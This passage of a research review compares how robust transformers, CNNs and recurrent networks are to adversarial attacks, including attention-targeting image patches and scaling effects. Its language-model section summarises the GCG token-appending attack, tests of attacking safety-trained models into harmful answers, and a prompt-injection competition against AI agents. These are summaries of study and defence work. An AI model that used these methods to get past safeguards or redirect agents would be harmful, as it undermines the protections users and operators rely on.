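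But a token has only one key, and the queries differ. If they pointed in all directions, moving the key towards some would move it away from others. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that the attack becomes easy when the queries cluster away from the keys. Moving a key a distance t towards the cluster's mean m then raises every score by roughly t‖m‖/√d. In simulations, a smaller change was enough when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the inputs' mean was further from zero.

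Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. The first layer's combined query-key matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 at random initialization, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

The best evidence that a single token can do this much damage comes from DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes the output of a CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch near the top-left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, and optimized it partly to raise one token's scores in the first attention layer. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and locating objects, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. For one version of DETR, the score fell from 54.4 to 2.1, compared with 31.8 under a standard attack with a patch of the same size. When they restored that one token, out of at least 625,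 to its value from the unaltered image, the score recovered to 48.9. Another version was less fragile and scored 21.0 under the same attack.

Standard gradient attacks partly miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in the early layers of the ViTs they measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attack that raises the attention scores directly, before the softmax. With a 16×16 patch in the corner, this lowered ViT-B's accuracy under attack from 13.5% to 2.6%. Adding momentum instead, so that each step also follows earlier gradients, lowered it to 3.1%, so a better optimizer can exploit most of the weakness without targeting attention.

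### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the two architectures using networks of similar size. They trained ResNet-50 with the DeiT-S recipe, and on unaltered images ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 79.9%. They altered some of the 196 squares that DeiT-S uses as tokens, either with natural corruptions such as noise and blur at the highest severity, or with pixels optimized over 10,000 steps to cause an error. The table gives each network's fooling rate, which is the share of images it got wrong after the change, counting only images that both networks had classified correctly before it.

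| Change | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted patches | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted patches | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 patches corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S is better in every row with natural corruption and worse in every row with an attack. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their visualizations, DeiT gives little weight to corrupted patches on the main object but shifts weight toward an adversarial patch.

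Two further experiments support this explanation. MLP-Mixer, a network that also cuts the image into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4% for one adversarial patch, about the same as ResNet-50. Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax made the transformers harder to fool, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In the calculation above, a temperature of 2 would reduce a score increase of 10 to 5, lowering the attacked token's weight from 99% to 43%. An attacker who can raise the score further could regain some of that weight.

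Swin, which computes attention only within small windows, was about as robust as the CNNs in this test, so the weakness against patches applies mainly to transformers with global attention.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker choose which patch to attack. The attack selects the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer of a transformer, or the patch with the largest gradients in a CNN. Attacking one 16×16 patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The gap was much smaller between two larger models, DeiT-B (19.0%) and ResNet-152 (22.6%).

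They then limited the number of pixels the attacker could change. When the attacker could change 0.4% of the pixels, all inside one patch, DeiT-S kept 16.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 26.5%. When the attacker could spread the same number of pixels over the whole image, DeiT-S kept 6.8% and ResNet-50 only 0.4%. This agrees with Croce and Hein's result for 100 pixels.

A plausible reason is that a ViT's first layer condenses each 16×16 square into one token, so changing a few pixels may change the token only slightly. Croce and Hein's work partly supports this. They replaced the first layer of a ResNet-50 with one that cuts the image into separate patches, then trained the network adversarially against ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, which it hadn't seen in training, rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the transformer's advantage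 on unfamiliar attacks comes partly from patches, which a CNN can use too.

The strength of the change also matters, but studies disagree about its effect. Fu and colleagues found that when each pixel in a single patch could change by at most 8/255, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 (66.8% against 51.2%). Gu and colleagues found the opposite under the same limit, with the attack fooling DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained models, whereas Gu and colleagues matched the models' training, and the two studies chose patch positions differently. The matched comparison is better evidence about architecture, so the claim that transformers are more robust to weak patch perturbations looks doubtful.

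### Stronger attacks and the choice of position

Croce and Hein built a simple but more thorough attack that briefly optimizes a 16×16 patch at every position, then continues for longer at the most promising fifth of the positions. It reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S to 0.0% and ResNet-50 to 1.2%. XCiT-S, the transformer variant whose attention compares channels, was the most robust of the three at 4.1%. Most of the gap that Fu and colleagues had measured between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was therefore due to attacks that failed to find the worst patch.

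CNNs may still have an advantage when the attacker can't choose the patch's position. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fooled ResNets most often, even when the object was in a corner, while DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's accuracy was near zero in both positions.

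The size of that advantage is uncertain. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 13.1% with a patch in the corner, and Croce and Hein later reduced it to 0%. Croce and Hein didn't report the same test for ResNet-50, whose 49.0% accuracy might also fall.

Adversarial training against small whole-image changes helps both transformers and convolutional networks withstand patches, but neither family has a consistent lead afterward. Under Croce and Hein's patch attack, adversarially trained DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy, compared with 21.9% for ConvNeXt-T and 14.5% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues compared a smaller pair and found accuracies of 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and 23.5% for ResNet-18.

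### Does the patch have to match the token grid?

Most of these attacks place the patch exactly over one token. If the weakness depended on this alignment, it would matter less in practice, because an attacker cannot position a printed sticker to the nearest pixel.

A finished patch is sensitive to its alignment with the token grid. Gu and colleagues moved patches made for DeiT-tiny sideways. The patches fooled the network on 2.5% of images after a shift of one pixel and on 29.2% after a shift of 16 pixels, which places the patch exactly over the next token. For ResNet-18, both figures were below 1%.

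Alignment makes the attack on a standard ViT easier but isn't necessary, because an attacker can also optimize a patch for an unaligned position from the start. With patches at random positions, Gu and colleagues' fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but they report that DeiT-S was still more vulnerable than the ResNet. In Croce and Hein's stronger attack, aligned patches raised the loss of DeiT-S much more than unaligned ones, but both reduced its accuracy to 0%. Unaligned patches worked slightly better against XCiT-S.

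Transformers are harder to attack with a patch that covers only part of a token. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that transformers compensate for patches smaller than a token, though ResNets and MLP-Mixer consistently withstood attacks on whole tokens better than transformers did. Lovisotto and colleagues also found smaller patches less effective against ViT-B, whose accuracy was 0.1% with a 16×16 patch, 6.3% with a 12×12 patch and 50.1% with an 8×8 patch.

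A patch that has to work on any image and at any position needs to be much larger. Mingzhen Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small network to generate such patches, each meant to make the model predict one chosen class. Against ViT-B/16, a 48×48 patch succeeded on 6.7% of images and an 80×80 patch, which covers about 13% of the image, succeeded on 97.1%. Against Swin, the 48×48 patch succeeded on 59.5%, so Swin's resistance to a single small patch doesn't carry over to larger ones.

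The kind of patch may also explain why Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S and ResNet-50 about equally robust in their matched comparison of 2021. Their attack pasted in ready-made textures, whereas Gu and colleagues optimized every pixel. A ready-made texture is less likely to produce the particular key that draws attention weight from all the queries.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

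Patch attacks also work on recent ViTs. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method for attacking CNN-based person detectors and used it on four ViTs that they had trained to tell whether an image contains a person. The patches, distorted in training to imitate creased clothing, made the ViTs miss the person in 40% to 99.97% of images, with a rate of 65% for DINOv3, a recent encoder from Meta. Apparently the method transferred from CNNs to ViTs, rather than the patches as the paper concludes, because it lists a separate optimization run for each ViT. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, far more than one token, so the high success rates are weak evidence about attention.

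Many vision-language models use a ViT to process images. Cools and colleagues cite AdvCLIP, an attack on CLIP, which maps images and their captions to nearby points. A single patch made for CLIP's encoder can disrupt every task built on that encoder. A convolutional encoder shared across tasks would have the same problem. Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, survey attacks on image captioning and on answering questions about images. They argue that the field needs attacks designed for transformers, rather than borrowed from CNN research, and a common framework for comparing such models.

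### Transfer between the two families

If the two architectures have different weaknesses, an adversarial example made for one should often fail to fool the other. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a perturbation radius of 0.062, using the best of three attacks for each pair of models. The table gives the share of examples made for one model that also fooled the other, among images that both had classified correctly.

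| Made for | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 23.8% |
| BiT, 50 layers | ViT-B/16 | 9.8% |
| BiT, 50 layers | ResNet-50 | 24.7% |
| BiT, 50 layers | BiT, 152 layers | 24.9% |

Attacks transfer poorly between ViTs and CNNs, and worse from CNN to ViT than from ViT to CNN. Transfer is also low in the last two rows, which compare only CNNs. Differences in training and size can evidently reduce transfer too, so low transfer isn't evidence about attention alone. Single-token patches transfer even less. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a 16×16 patch made for one network fooled another on at most 2.2% of images, even when both were ResNets or both were DeiTs.

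### Combining a transformer with a CNN

Mahmood and colleagues built a defence on the low transfer of adversarial examples between models. For each input, their system randomly picks either a ViT-L/16 or a large BiT model and returns its answer. ImageNet examples made to fool the ViT always do so, but they fool the BiT only 26.3% of the time, so they should fool the combined system about 63% of the time.

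The defence worked well against attackers who could not see the weights. One such attack, RayS, may query the system 10,000 times per image and receives only the predicted class. Compared with a single model, the combination raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet, with no real loss of ordinary accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the random choice, because RayS relies on detecting when the predicted class changes, and random choice can change the class for the same image.

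Mahmood and colleagues also tested a more capable attacker, which had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them by querying the defence, and used them to train a substitute ViT. Adversarial examples made on the substitute lowered the combination's accuracy further, to 57%, which was still 26 points above a single model's.

Attackers who have the weights can target both models at once. Mahmood and colleagues built such an attack themselves, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack. At each step it moves every pixel according to the sign of

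$$\alpha_{1}\,\nabla L_{\text{CNN}} \;+\; \alpha_{2}\,\varphi\odot\nabla L_{\text{ViT}},$$

where the L terms are the two models' losses, φ is a map of where the ViT's attention goes, and α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the models. It succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images. The balance matters a great deal: with equal weights, the defence kept 47.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% after tuning. Examples that fool both models therefore exist for most images, even though an attack on one model rarely finds them.

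Later work also weakens the assumption that adversarial examples transfer poorly between models. Vatsa and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Wei and colleagues that improves transfer between transformers by skipping some of the attention gradients and changing only a subset of patches at each step. Fu and colleagues note that such methods also improve transfer from ViTs to CNNs. The transfer rates in the table are therefore lower limits, and a defence that relies on low transfer may weaken as attacks improve.

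## Do more parameters and more data make a model more robust?

Transformers usually have more parameters and more training data than the networks they replaced, so scale may account for some of the robustness credited to attention. The effect of scale depends mostly on whether the training includes attacks. With ordinary training, larger models and datasets help against natural corruptions but do little against a strong attacker. With adversarial training, both help a great deal, at least on images. A theorem also gives a minimum size for any network that memorizes noisy data while remaining smooth.

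### The Bubeck–Sellke law

Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, so about n parameters are enough to fit n training examples. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network with Lipschitz constant L outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move the input by at least 1/L to bring an output of +1 down to 0.

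Suppose a network f has p parameters, and write σ² for the noise level, the average variance that remains in the labels once the input is known. Then, with high probability over the choice of training examples,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

The condition on the left means that the training error is γ below the noise level, so the network has memorized some of the noise. The Ω̃ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

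MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Leaving out γ/σ and the hidden factors, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls as the network grows:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 470,000 | 10 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

These values are for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. At the smallest network's steepest point, changing the input by less than 4% of its length therefore changes the output by 1.

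The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. On high-dimensional inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. The probability that it matches the labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them matches the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives a lower bound of about √(nd/p).

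Bubeck and Sellke also showed that this limit is close to the best possible. A model can store every training input and label, which takes n(d+1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each stored input. The result fits all the labels, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. But it outputs zero on almost every new input, so a smooth fit isn't necessarily a useful classifier.

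The theorem needs three assumptions. The network's output must change gradually with its parameters, whose values must not be astronomically large. The labels must contain noise, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them stay close to their average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. A mixture of such distributions may lack it, but the theorem also covers mixtures. The factor d comes from isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this assumption and obtained a limit of order √(n/p) for bounded inputs. For MNIST, this limit is already down to 1 at 60,000 parameters.

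### Why enough parameters don't guarantee robustness

The theorem gives a minimum, so a network can have nd parameters and still be far from smooth. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, demonstrated this with two simplified models. One is a random features model, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. For activation functions whose average slope isn't zero, they proved that the model's sensitivity at a typical test point grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters it has.

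Their second model approximates a two-layer network whose weights move little during training. With an even activation function, which gives the same output for x and −x, its sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), which matches the law. So two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in robustness, partly because of their activation functions. Neither model is a convolutional network or a transformer, but the law gives the same limit for those two architectures when the number and size of their parameters match, because it depends on no other property of the network.

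The law also covers only networks that fit the training data more closely than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can avoid the problem. Under the law, more data makes robustness harder to achieve. If the same network memorizes ten times as many noisy examples, the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about 3.2. The law is therefore a reason to expect robustness from larger models, but not from larger datasets.

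*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, November 2026) extends the law to cases including networks with many outputs and training examples that depend on one another, and gives explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs, the factor in front of the square root is at most 1/512, so the limit of 28 for the smallest MNIST network drops below 0.06. With these constants, which Peter did not try to optimize, the theorem describes how the limit scales but proves almost nothing about a network of that size.

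Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. They assumed that MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which gives a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For the 14-million-image version of ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension in the thousands and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust image model had. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would reduce the minimum to roughly 560 million parameters, a size that image models have already passed.

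### Larger vision models with ordinary training

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) varies model size and the amount of pretraining data separately. Its ViTs have 86 to 632 million parameters and its ResNets have 23 to 965 million. The models were pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

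On corrupted images, data mattered most for the ViTs. After pretraining on the smallest dataset, they were less robust than ResNets of similar size, and making them larger didn't help. With the middle dataset, they gained no more from added parameters than ResNets did. With the largest, they were more robust than ResNets against most corruptions and gained more from added parameters.

Larger models and models with more pretraining data tended to keep higher accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. But under an eight-step PGD attack, the benefit of size tapered off above 300 million parameters for the models with the most data. ViTs already had a clear advantage over ResNets under PGD among models that had seen only ImageNet, so the advantage didn't depend on the extra data.

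Shao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about pretraining. At their smallest perturbation radius, 0.001, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet kept 13.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million web images kept 8.1%, and a related network pretrained on 100 million kept 6.5%, although both were more accurate than the ImageNet-only network on unaltered images. Robustness also did not increase consistently with model size. Among three ViTs with the same pretraining, the largest, ViT-L, kept 46.6% accuracy, more than ViT-B but slightly less than the much smaller ViT-S.

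Several differences may explain the disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a weaker attack, and their largest dataset was labelled, whereas the large CNNs in the other study learned from web images by semi-supervised methods. The disagreement matters little in practice, because even a small perturbation defeated most of these defences: at a radius of 0.003, slightly less than one colour step, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' three ViTs to between 5.4% and 8.5% and that of both pretrained CNNs to zero.

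Scale helps more when the changes are visible and the attacker doesn't tailor them to the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against overlaid geometric masks, corruptions, artistic renditions and similar changes. The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect. Data quality mattered too. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was the largest DINOv2, an encoder trained on a curated collection. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly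 as robust.

### Scaling up adversarial training

Adversarial training benefits from scale much more clearly. The most detailed measurements come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10 images, with an attack radius of 8/255. CIFAR-10 itself has far too few images for such a study, so they generated 5 to 100 million synthetic ones. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their fitted law for the loss is

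$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however far both grow. Lower-quality images raise E and make additional data less useful.

According to the scaling law, parameters and images should grow at about the same rate. One fit gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52, so a network trained with 100 times the computation should have about 9 times as many parameters and see about 11 times as many images. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. It reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images with the same computation reached 71.6%. The best network in the study reached 73.7%.

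The predicted ceiling is about 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. It also applies to only one family of CNNs.

A small experiment with people suggests that the ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. By the study's criteria, 727 of these no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and in 39% of those the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. If people classify all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy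 rises to 79.5%. So on 32×32-pixel images, a radius of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what the picture shows, and no model should be expected to score 100%.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did the same kind of scaling with vision transformers on ImageNet. To keep the computation manageable, they trained first on shrunken images with one- or two-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, with computation relative to the first row.

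| Model | Largest training set | Computation | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L, longer training | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H, longer training | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
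| ViT-L, longer training | LAION-400M, 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H, longer training | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation and added 0.2 points of robust accuracy when the models were trained on ImageNet alone. The same change added 2.2 points when the training set had ten times as many images. Replacing ImageNet with the larger set also improved ViT-L by 1.4 points, even though the number of samples processed during training stayed the same.

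The largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a Swin transformer with 197 million parameters, and the new model used about 12 times as much computation. It also improved on earlier models against ℓ2 attacks, which its training had not included, raising accuracy from 56.2% to 70.4%. The Bubeck–Sellke law probably doesn't explain these gains, because the model has fewer parameters than training images and so is unlikely to have memorized much of their noise.

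Scale also changed which architecture did better. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD and ViT-B reached 52.5%. With 400 million more images, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. This is some evidence that transformers make better use of very large datasets in adversarial training, as they do in ordinary training. But ViT-L has about 50% more parameters than ConvNeXt-L, and Wang and colleagues chose their training settings by testing them on a ViT. A comparison at matched size, like those made with smaller networks, would be more convincing.

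### Language models with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of transformer language models: Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models as classifiers, for example to recognize spam or to judge whether a film review is positive. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens among those ten, keeps the best one and repeats.

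Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

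In a separate test of whether models refuse harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. These models had safety training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from safety training.

Their adversarial training experiments support this. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacker placed the added tokens slightly before the end of the text. When the tokens came at the beginning, robustness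 did not transfer reliably at any model size.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate on the spam examples as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relation is close to a straight line, with a slope below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.8, for instance, the attacker would need only about 1.7 times as much compute when the defender doubled theirs. At a fixed model size, the attacker therefore succeeds more often when both sides double their compute.

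For the same amount of computation spent on defence, an attacker needs more computation to attack a larger model. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters, one kind of attack and one kind of defence. Attacks on larger models also take more computation simply because each query does.

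### Capability and robustness in recent models

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so recent studies compare robustness with general capability rather than size. Capability reflects data, size and later training, so it is only a rough measure of scale. These studies test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more capable agents were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but there were so many exceptions that capability and vulnerability had little or no consistent relation. Reasoning for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini hardly at all.

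A later competition gave a similar result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both were among the most capable models of their time, and it correlated only weakly with capability. Participants could choose which anonymized model to attack and for how long, so small differences between models mean little, but those choices are unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference.

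*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) compared ten newer models by the share of their score that they lost when the researchers disturbed their interaction with a task. More capable models lost slightly less, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by only one point on the capability index, yet on one benchmark one of them lost more than ten times as much of its score as the other.

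## Are transformer language models more robust than recurrent ones?

Pretrained transformers withstand word substitutions and unfamiliar text better than the LSTMs and convolutional networks they replaced. Most comparisons changed the pretraining along with the architecture, however, so the advantage may not come from the architecture. Attackers can also defeat undefended models of all three types. Newer recurrent models come closer to transformers in size and ability, but a short passage can overwrite much of the stored memory in some of them, a weakness transformers don't share.

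### What counts as a small change to a text

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for an adversarial text: people give it the same label as the original, it keeps the original's meaning, and it reads naturally. No norm measures any of these, so researchers use substitute measures.

- **Character edits** swap, insert or delete letters. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, note that a spell checker can often undo them. Typing errors produce similar edits by accident, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) treats these separately from edits that an attacker selects using the model's gradients.
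- **Word substitution** lets the attacker replace each word with one from a list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud list up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in a table of word vectors. A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes for every word has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions, far too many to check one by one.
- **Embedding perturbation** moves the word vectors themselves, mostly to points that aren't words.

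Closeness in embedding space is also a poor guide to meaning. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) looked for replacement words that changed the embedding of the whole sentence as little as possible, and one of the resulting restaurant reviews called the desserts "absolutely great soluble". People judging whether the altered reviews were positive or negative agreed with the original label for 68.8% of the reviews made to fool BERT and only 52.1% of those made to fool an LSTM, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these changes therefore probably garbled the meaning, and some of the LSTM's errors may not be failures of robustness. Jin and colleagues filtered their substitutions more strictly, and people gave the original and altered versions of a film review the same label 92% of the time.

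### Classifiers before and after an attack

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs. It deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction, then replaces those words with synonyms until the prediction changes. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
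| IMDB (film reviews, full length) | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| AG (news topics) | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

Under attack, BERT kept 3 to 14 points more accuracy than the LSTM and the CNN, and the attack had to change a larger share of the input words (6.1% on IMDB, against 5.1% for the LSTM and 3.5% for the CNN). The advantage disappeared on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT fell from 89.4% to 4.0% and ESIM, a model built on LSTMs, fell from 86.5% to 5.1%. BERT was also pretrained, while the CNN and the LSTM had only pretrained word vectors, so these results can't separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining.

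The choice of defence matters far more than the choice among these three architectures. Bouri and Saoud compared twelve defences for BERT on IMDB, including their own. Accuracy under TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, ranged from 9.5% to 90.6%, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. Their method adds a training penalty based on an upper bound on how strongly each input coordinate can affect each output. Under a different substitution attack, it raised a CNN's accuracy from 0.6% to 76.3% and that of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, from 0.2% to 76.8%.

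CNNs and LSTMs are about equally robust in these tests, though not on every task. On reading comprehension, *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that the LSTMs did much better than the CNNs under every attack tested.

### Separating attention from pretraining

Hsieh and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of architecture, because they also trained a small three-layer BERT without pretraining. They took 100 Yelp reviews that all the models classified correctly and let the attacker replace one word in each. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

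| How the attack chooses the change | LSTM | BERT without pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| From a list of synonyms | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word with the lowest attention score | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Word with the highest attention score | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Greedy search for the weakest word | 79% | 53% | 52% |

Under the greedy search, pretraining made no difference, and both transformers did about 26 points better than the LSTM. With synonyms, the transformer without pretraining kept a little over half of BERT's advantage over the LSTM. But when the attack targeted the word with the lowest attention score, the transformer without pretraining was twice as vulnerable as the LSTM, which doesn't fit Hsieh and colleagues' conclusion that self-attention is consistently more robust. (Their LSTM had an attention layer on top, so it also had attention scores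 to target.) Together, these results are some evidence that attention itself helps, but they come from one dataset and only 100 reviews, so each figure has a sampling error of up to five points. On MultiNLI, which is like SNLI but has more varied and complex sentences, the greedy attack succeeded against the LSTM 95% of the time and against BERT 75% of the time. The transformer without pretraining learned that task too poorly to include.

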